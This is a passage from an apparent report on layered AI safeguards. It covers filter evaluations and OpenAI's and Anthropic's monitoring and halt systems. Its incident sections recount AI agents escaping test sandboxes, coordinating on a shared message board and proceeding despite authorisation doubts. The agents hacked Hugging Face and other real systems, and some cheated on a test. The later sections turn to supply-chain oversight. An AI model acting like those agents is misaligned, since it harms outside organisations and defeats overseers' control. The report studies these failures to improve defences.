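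| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Share of earlier successes that remained |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 16% | – |
| Refusal training | About 14% | 88% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% | 14% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% | 25% |

The output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else, so it clearly didn't just duplicate the input filter. But these four figures can't show whether the gain was multiplicative, because they give the output filter's effect only with the input filter in place. If the two filters fail independently, the output filter without the input filter should let through 3.5% of attacks, a quarter of the 14% that get through with neither. If it actually let through only 1%, independence would predict about 0.14% with both filters (2% × 1% ÷ 14%), and the observed 0.5% would be more than three times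 that.

The prompts are also an unusual sample, because participants wrote them to get past both filters. They often did this by changing the question so much that even a model without safeguards gave a useless answer, which explains why only 16% of the prompts succeeded with no safeguards. People attacking a system with just one filter would have written different prompts, and more than 2% of those might well have succeeded.

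*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* gives more direct evidence from seven jailbreak defences. Their failures were correlated, so the combined defences stopped fewer jailbreaks than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on about 7,000 conversations from people trying to get dangerous information. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Adding the probe to the larger of the two classifiers also reduced successful attacks more than adding the smaller classifier did, even though the probe and the classifiers had learned from the same kind of examples. Adding a filter that uses different information may therefore reduce successful attacks more than adding another that reads the same text.

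The way a company connects its filters also affects how many harmful conversations get through. Suppose one filter misses 2% of harmful conversations and another misses 5%, and their misses are independent. If either filter can block a conversation, 0.1% get past both. In a two-stage system, the second filter checks only what the first flags. The system then misses 2% at the first stage and 5% of the remaining 98% at the second, or about 6.9% in total.

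The second stage in such a system saves money and reduces false alarms, but it does not catch what the first stage misses, so a diagram showing the two as separate slices of Swiss cheese would be misleading. To limit the harm from those misses, Anthropic set the first stage to flag far more conversations than it expected to block.

Some faults appear only when a company puts the parts together. In the prototype test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately, to find weak parts, and together, to catch such faults.

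### The less tested safeguards

There is much less evidence on access control, account monitoring and human review than on filters. The Frontier Model Forum describes how companies use these three safeguards but gives hardly any measurements of how well they work. For example, it notes that Microsoft employees review some flagged content on the company's Azure OpenAI Service and that people may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but it doesn't report how many dangerous users the reviewers catch.

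Safeguards such as identity checks and monitoring are harder to test than filters because they deal with people's behaviour over time. A tester can send a filter thousands of harmful requests in a day. To test an identity check, a company would need people to try false documents or borrowed accounts. To test monitoring, it would need realistic misuse hidden among the activity of many ordinary users.

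Monitoring could still add a lot to a good filter. Testers of Anthropic's final system found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, but an ordinary user who made that many suspicious requests would risk losing their account. If the company closed an average of one account per thousand failed attempts, someone who needed as many attempts as the testers would lose about 200 accounts. This calculation is rough, and it wouldn't apply to an attacker who learned a working method from someone else, but it suggests that tests of filters alone may understate the protection of the whole system.

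Staged release and restrictions on a model's actions limit the harm if the filters fail. A company might first offer a model to a few business customers, or require human approval before an AI agent runs code. The Frontier Model Forum considers such restrictions especially relevant to systems that act on their own, where the danger may come from the model rather than its user.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use was limited, and that developers differed widely in how much they disclosed. In August, GovAI reviewed the evidence on monitoring, access control and three other current practices, along with their limitations, and set priorities for further research on each. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for measures across society to complement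 the technical safeguards around a model.

Results for monitoring may also go out of date quickly. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. A company that relies on monitoring to catch what its filters miss would therefore need to retest both with each new model.

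## Company records and incident reports from 2025 and 2026

AI companies' records can show how monitoring and human review work in daily use, which laboratory tests rarely measure. The most informative records from 2025 and 2026 concern internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models being tested had interfered with outside organisations' systems while many of the safeguards meant for customers were not running.

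### OpenAI's safeguards from research to release

OpenAI's earlier written rules dealt mainly with release. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, required the company to reduce the dangers of a model rated "High" before deploying it. Only a model rated "Critical", the top level, also needed safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered released models, and covered internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

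OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) applies defence in depth to the whole life of a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, describes four kinds of protection. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended and limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. It also blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that staff can step in. The emphasis changes as the model moves towards public use.

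| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | The model's training, filters and later investigation of misuse |

At the research stage, OpenAI does not yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm, because the model has not finished its safety training. Researchers also sometimes run very large groups of agents, AI systems that act on their own to carry out tasks. In one project, 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI therefore runs each task in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the task from the real one. A further boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

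Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and messages between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). A company is better off learning of such gaps from its own tests, but these findings also suggest that no single barrier is dependable.

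The risk changes when OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before then, OpenAI tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. The company also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that customers will face. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, must normally also use Auto-Review, which checks for risky actions and refers them back to the user.

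For a public release, OpenAI adds safety tests and has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and staff look for misuse across several accounts, which may catch some people who return under a new name. OpenAI offers some advanced cybersecurity and biology abilities only to vetted specialists.

At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may examine the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. These reviews seem to affect the company's decisions, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. But the company is mostly judging its own work, and under the 2025 framework its management could reject the advisory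 group's recommendations.

OpenAI also wants written evidence before it continues training its most advanced models. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries, because models can behave unexpectedly at each new level of ability.

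### The central halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping models across the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It does this in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, model output also stops. This is a sensible default, because a fault interrupts research instead of leaving models running with no way to stop them.

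However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. The system cannot make up for a monitor that misses the problem or for staff who take hours to decide what an alert means. OpenAI has automated the decision in one case. If monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system pauses the job and alerts security staff.

### How Anthropic's safeguards compare

Anthropic's rules also focused at first on release and theft. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and made the model's weights harder to steal.

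Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a newer safeguard for tests, a classifier that looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing or trying to leave its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, by contrast, staff who received a severe alert were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

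Blocking at once has a clear advantage against agents because they can do a lot in half an hour. But the classifier must recognise the danger immediately, whereas a slower review can consider a long series of actions that each look harmless. The two approaches would work well together, and OpenAI's automatic pause brings its approach closer to Anthropic's.

Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems. It found faulty settings that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

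### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release, did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

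The first signs came two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file and left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, until the service became a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, some agents had also gained access to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around that time.

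A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the security test and identified the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service. Another alert came the next day, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service.

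Responders took the service offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response still had not understood the importance of the message board, even though the earlier responders knew about it. Within a day, agents had built another board and reached the internet again.

The main break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and used the login details of several Hugging Face users. They then targeted OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a group of research computers there.

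Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the main break-in began, it connected the alert to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July and reported no effect on its customers' data.

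### Which layers were missing and which failed

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. It had not extended other safeguards to the tests.

| Safeguard | State during the July tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Present, but the main model was a research prototype | Some agents refused to join in, while many others carried on |
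| Filters against cyber misuse | Turned off to measure full ability | They could not block dangerous actions |
| Standard instructions and Auto-Review | Not in use | Agents acted without these checks |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | In use on many other projects, but not here | It gave no warning |
| Isolation from the internet | In use | Agents got past it |
| Security alerts and staff response | In use | Staff let the test continue in June, restarted testing in July after partial repairs, and began stopping it on 19 July |
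| Hugging Face's own security | In use | It did not prevent the break-in, but staff found it before OpenAI did |

With so much turned off, OpenAI depended heavily on isolation, which depended on a service that many separate tasks shared. The same service let the agents exchange messages and reach the internet. The flooded electrical panels at Fukushima were a similar shared weakness.

The message board also connected test runs that should have been independent. An agent that found a new route could share it with all the others. In one case, an agent questioned in its written reasoning whether an action was authorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A failure rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for agents that can communicate.

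In James Reason's terms, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue was an active error. One latent condition was the test itself, which gave agents no good way to stop when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of these agents had already found the right answer by cheating. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scoring would have accepted the answer.

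OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In later tests, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company says it believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident.

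These tests support leaving more safeguards on, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented everything. OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, an advantage the monitor would not have had in July. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents are running. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports California's claim that about 1,200 agents used the message board. If the normal safeguards cut the share of agents that would attack an outside system from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one attack among 1,200 agents acting independently would still be about 70%.

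### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks that could execute code or use the internet. It then allowed tasks to resume one by one. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

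In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and rewards it for good results. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication.

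OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, and AI investigators then study suspicious cases more closely. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic's latest filters, which do a narrower job, add only about 1%. The extra computing power required may help explain why OpenAI had not monitored tests that it believed were isolated.

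On 20 September, soon after the new system was introduced, an agent learning to use search exploited a configuration error and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. If this was the most severe kind of alert, they took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allowed.

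Detection was still much better than in the spring and summer, when agents had reached the internet almost eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It then blocked the route at two independent layers, so that a mistake in one would not reopen the route. This applies the main lesson of the probability argument, but OpenAI has not published a failure rate for either layer.

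The pauses show that a developer can accept expensive delays when its safeguards fall short, but not that a competitor would do the same or that OpenAI would pause for a danger its monitors had missed. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left a test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. As in OpenAI's tests, the filters that protect Anthropic's products against cyber misuse were off.

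The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

The false description of the environment explains only part of this behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of harm in its reasoning. Anthropic nevertheless considers the incidents narrow. In each one, a single copy of Claude was working on its assigned exercise, did not hide its actions, and in some cases tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told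 the model to carry out a cyberattack.

An agent could also do harm without hacking. Suppose an agent with internet access is practising filling in forms and sends the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip could waste detectives' time or draw suspicion to an innocent person. Anyone with a web browser can send a tip, so a classifier for detecting escapes or hacking might not flag it. Requiring a person's approval before the model submits forms on real websites would be more useful. A monitoring rule limited to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would also miss the tip if a smaller model sent it.

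### Why tests were a weak point

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentions that a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system during a test. Meta blamed an independent testing company, which had set up the environment incorrectly. Both Meta and Anthropic relied on a partner to isolate the model and apparently did not check the isolation well enough.

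Developers test a model's most dangerous abilities to decide how much protection it needs. If they turn off its filters for the test, the model may have less protection than it will ever have in public use. They can't avoid this entirely, because a refusal or a blocked action would distort the result. But monitoring the model's reasoning and blocking attempts to leave the test environment don't change its score, so developers have much less reason to go without these safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now extended them to more tests.

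Many of OpenAI's agents also looked for ways around restrictions that blocked them. This makes restrictions less useful as safeguards and suggests that developers should treat an agent's first attempt to get around one as a warning. People at OpenAI saw such warnings in May and June but did not connect them or pass them on to the right colleagues, a problem that more sensitive monitors would not have solved.

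The outsiders had no control over any of these safeguards. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it could not switch on OpenAI's filters. It also did not know where the attack came from, so it could not ask OpenAI to stop the test. Prompt notification matters a great deal to an organisation in this position. Once OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened, the two companies could investigate together and replace the stolen login details.

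### What companies leave out

Incident reports reveal faults that a laboratory test would probably miss, such as the poor communication between OpenAI's teams. But the company involved holds most of the evidence and has an interest in how the public interprets it. Outsiders did examine parts of OpenAI's account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check its findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own assessment of the models' behaviour. Hugging Face, which had its own records, also published a 23-page report. Fortune (2026) describes how pressure then grew on OpenAI to release more of its own account.

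Most incidents have no victim with detailed records. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accused it of obstructing the state's investigations. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped, or roughly a third. No court has yet tested these claims, and the two sides may count incidents differently.

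OpenAI's current policy is to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and to publish cases when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This should make more cases public, but the company still decides what is appropriate. OpenAI published its fullest description of its safeguards two days after California filed its suit, so that document can be read partly as a defence of the company.

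The number of published incidents is also a poor measure for comparing developers. Anthropic found its cases by searching a very large number of records, and a company that searched less would have found fewer. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a misleadingly low failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone.

Successful safeguards are even harder to see, because an attack that a filter stops at the first step has no victim and usually no public report. The known incidents are mostly cases in which several layers failed, so they can't show how often layers succeed. For example, OpenAI's network controls initially stopped one agent from reaching the internet during the July tests, but this is public only because the agent later found another way through. Companies could fill some of this gap by publishing how many dangerous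 actions each safeguard stopped, how many it missed and how many tasks it covered. Outsiders could then start to estimate whether the layers fail together in real use.

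## What each party can see and do, from data providers to users

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's server records showed what the intruders had done, but not whose agents they were. OpenAI had the records that could show this. Throughout the value chain, each party sees part of what happens and controls some of the safeguards, and the party that notices a danger often cannot stop it.

### Data providers

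A data provider knows more than anyone else about where its material came from. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, explains that some providers are platforms that collect their own users' posts, while others gather or label material from elsewhere. A platform can see which account wrote a post and whether hundreds of similar posts came from the same place, but a developer who receives only the text can't. The platform is therefore in the best position to catch someone planting poisoned documents. In tests by Souly and colleagues, about 250 such documents were enough for an attack to work.

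A data provider can correct its dataset, but not the models that others have already trained on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images, linked to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and the next year published a cleaned version, but developers had already trained image models on the original.

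A data provider usually doesn't know how a developer will filter the material or what else will go into the same model, and it has limited reason to find out. Reddit, for example, now requires a licence for commercial use of its data, and its agreement with OpenAI is worth about $70 million, according to news reports. That gives Reddit a reason to control who copies its posts, but less reason to pay for safety checks that mainly benefit the developer's customers.

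One data provider's mistakes can also reach several competing developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to trace links between organisations and found that Scale AI had prepared or labelled data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If such a firm gave its workers a poor definition of a dangerous answer, models from different companies could share a blind spot.

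### Four roles for infrastructure providers

A company that rents out computing power can see the scale of a customer's work but very little of its content. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limited view is enough to make such companies useful intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and proposes four roles for them.

The provider protects its buildings, computers and networks, which makes it harder for thieves to steal a model's weights or training data. Because it serves many customers, it can spread the cost of good security among them. These protections don't help much if the developer's own staff are careless with passwords.

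**Record-keeping.** The provider records who its customers are and how much computing power they use. It already needs much of this information for billing. After an incident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained or ran the system that caused it.

**Verifying** means that the provider checks what customers tell it or the authorities. A customer might say that it is training several small models when its use of the chips looks more like one very large training run. The provider could ask for an explanation and refer the case to a regulator if the answer was unconvincing.

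The provider can enforce rules by slowing down a customer's work, stopping it or closing the account. This is a powerful safeguard because the customer can't train or run a large model without chips. But it is also blunt, since cutting off a company that serves hospitals would interrupt the hospitals' work too.

The table lists some measurements that providers could use for verification, along with Heim and colleagues' assessment of how easily a customer could disguise each one.

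| Measurement | What it can reveal | Difficulty of disguising it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips rented | Whether the customer could train a very large model | Very hard or impossible |
| Hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard or impossible |
| Electricity use | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training a model or running one | Possible, but expensive |
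| Traffic between servers | Whether the servers are working together on one large task | Possible, but perhaps expensive |

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do up to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The customer can't have done more than

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ calculations

This is just over 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required reports on some training runs. But chips rarely work at full speed, and if these averaged 40% of it, the figure would be about 4 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. Billing records alone can therefore rule out a very large training run more easily than they can prove one.

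A customer could try to stay below a computing-power threshold by dividing the work among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for the largest models. A new generation typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so the customer would need more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set just above existing models, and few companies can supply computing power on that scale.

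The method is much weaker for small jobs. Maiwald and colleagues restored an ability that filtering had removed from a biological model with no more than about $80 of computing time, which no threshold for giant training runs would catch. The measurements also reveal little about what a model is learning, because training on virology papers can look much the same as training on novels. To check the content, the provider would need the customer's code and data, or special hardware that proves a fact about them without revealing the rest. Such hardware exists, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this purpose in ordinary operations.

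### Privacy, competition and the rules adopted so far

Customers have good reasons to object to a provider inspecting their work. Training data may include medical records or trade secrets, and governments could demand whatever the provider collects. In 2022, for example, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States for not protecting Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues therefore reject routine access to customers' code and data, and would limit checks to the few companies that use enormous amounts of computing power.

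One objection is that complex rules favour large companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford to build verification systems, while a small cloud company may not be able to. These three also develop AI, so detailed monitoring could show them what a rival is doing. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition because the checks would apply only to work costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold would exempt small customers, but cloud companies could still monitor their large rivals.

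An infrastructure provider has little reason to report a developer or cut off its service when the two are the same company or depend on each other financially. Google trains its models on its own computers. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases, but these measures remove much of the convenience of using the provider as an intermediary.

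Governments have adopted only part of the proposal. The 2023 executive order required US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules for checking customers' identities in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rules as a proposal in March 2025.

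The United States has since gone further in restricting access from abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), these are companies based in Macau, or in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Another rule in the Federal Register requires customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access as a condition of some chip exports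 to China.

These rules give data centres a role in verification, which the threat of losing access to chips helps to enforce. But the rules are meant to control which countries can use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as closing a loophole in existing restrictions. The checks would not stop an American developer from training a dangerous model with poor safeguards.

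A bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let US cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), an article from the IANS news agency. A company that reported a large customer might lose business to one that didn't, so companies may report least often when the most money is at stake.

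### Developers and hosting platforms

The developer knows most about the model, including how it was trained and what it did in tests before release. If the model is closed, the developer can also see patterns across its customers. An airline might notice one strange request to its chatbot, while the developer could notice the same wording in requests to 50 companies and update the filters for all of them. This view has gaps, because the developer has agreed not to keep records of some business customers' conversations.

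The developer often doesn't know enough about a customer's business to tell a harmful answer from a useful one. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells cleaning products and BB guns, but whose chatbot refuses questions about them because the model's developer has restricted those subjects. The developer may also allow an answer that is safe for most people but dangerous for a hospital patient.

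A developer earns money when people use its model, but if the model causes harm, much of that harm falls on other people. Bad publicity and lawsuits make the developer bear some of the consequences, but not all of them. Large developers can also set contract terms that customers can't negotiate, including terms that disclaim responsibility for faults. A small company that has built its product around one model may have to accept these terms because switching would mean retesting and partly rebuilding the product.

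Hosting platforms can see how often people download an open-weight model and which altered versions they upload, which the model's developer can't. A platform can scan files for malicious code, require people to identify themselves before a download, or remove a model. In 2022, a YouTuber released GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum. Hugging Face blocked downloads of it that June, after many people had already downloaded it.

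The platform can't see how people use a model on their own computers, and it hosts too many models to test each one thoroughly. Cen and colleagues mention an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face. A scan for malicious code won't detect that someone has removed a model's refusals, because a modified model is still an ordinary file of numbers. The platform also benefits from being open and easy to use, and users who dislike its restrictions can share files elsewhere.

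### Why downstream developers are hard to regulate

A downstream developer can increase the risk by making a model more capable, as well as by weakening its safeguards. For example, a company that improves a model's chemistry skills for pharmaceutical research may also make it more useful to someone developing a poison. Williams and colleagues point out that such changes can be deliberate or accidental, and that either kind can undermine rules that apply only to the original developer.

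The downstream developer is often the only party that knows exactly what it changed and which customers the product is for. It can test the new version on realistic cases, add filters and limit what the product can do. But it has limited knowledge of the original model, so it may not recognise which of its changes are dangerous. A small firm trying to launch before a competitor also has a strong incentive to test the features its customers asked for and little else.

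One response is to regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring them to test modified models for new dangers and report incidents. But there are many of them worldwide, from individuals working at home to large corporations, and a duty that a bank could meet easily might stop a two-person company from releasing anything. Williams and colleagues suggest that any such rules should cover only the developers most likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

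Governments could instead require the original developer to limit dangerous modifications. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own interface can do this by checking the customer's training data and the resulting model. This approach involves far fewer companies, but it might lead them to forbid useful changes too. It is also much weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can act only before it publishes the weights.

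The least restrictive option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify who is liable under existing law when a modified model causes harm. Williams and colleagues favour starting with guidance and including downstream risks in any rules for original developers. They would add direct duties for some downstream developers if those measures left too much risk. This order seems sensible, although people may already have copied a modified model by the time a government has clear evidence that it is dangerous.

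### Deployers and users

The deployer knows the setting in which people rely on the system. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. A developer who did not know the policy could not have recognised the error. The airline could have tested the chatbot with common questions about refunds or had it send customers to the correct page. When the customer sought compensation, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument.

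Deployers can require human approval, limit what a system can change, and keep a way of working without AI in case it fails. However, they rarely know what a supplier has changed in the latest version. Their incentives also conflict, since many adopt AI to save staff time and careful checking takes up some of the time saved.

Only users always know what they want an answer for. An honest user can be a useful safeguard, as when a patient notices that a summary of her medical history mentions an operation she never had. A dishonest user, such as a fraudster, is hard to detect because he can hide his purpose from every filter. Most users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether an error is rare or part of a pattern. Reporting an error takes effort and mostly benefits other people. Large organisations have more influence as users because a supplier may change its product to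 keep their business.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many of these parties depend on the same small group of companies. To map relationships between organisations, Cen and colleagues began with searches about 36 major model developers and collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships from these documents. They then checked a random sample of 50 relationships, confirming 45 in full and finding an error in one. They couldn't check the other four, for reasons such as a missing web page.

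The table covers links between companies, such as investments, partnerships and sales.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. To calculate it, economists square each company's share and add up the results. If four companies each have a quarter of the market, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and dividing 1 by the index gives 4. The same calculation for chips and computing power gives 18.4, so the links are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally, although the map includes 740.

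These figures count reported relationships, not money or chips, so they aren't market shares in the usual sense. They also overstate the importance of companies that issue many press releases, and they probably miss many relationships in other countries because the searches were run in English from San Francisco. Cen and colleagues think concentration by revenue would be higher. They also conclude that concentration is increasing. The share of links held by the top 10% did rise, but so did the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which suggests that concentration fell.

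The map is more convincing on who depends on whom. It places 1,817 organisations within two steps downstream of Nvidia. A customer could easily miss some of the more indirect connections. For example, IBM rents models from OpenAI for some of its clients' applications. A business that bought one AI tool from IBM and a backup from another company might find that both used an OpenAI model and failed together.

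When everyone uses one supplier, the worst case can get much worse even if the expected number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, one hospital fails per year on average, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same system and any failure affects them all at once, the average is still one per year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all of them fail together and patients can't go to another hospital nearby for help.

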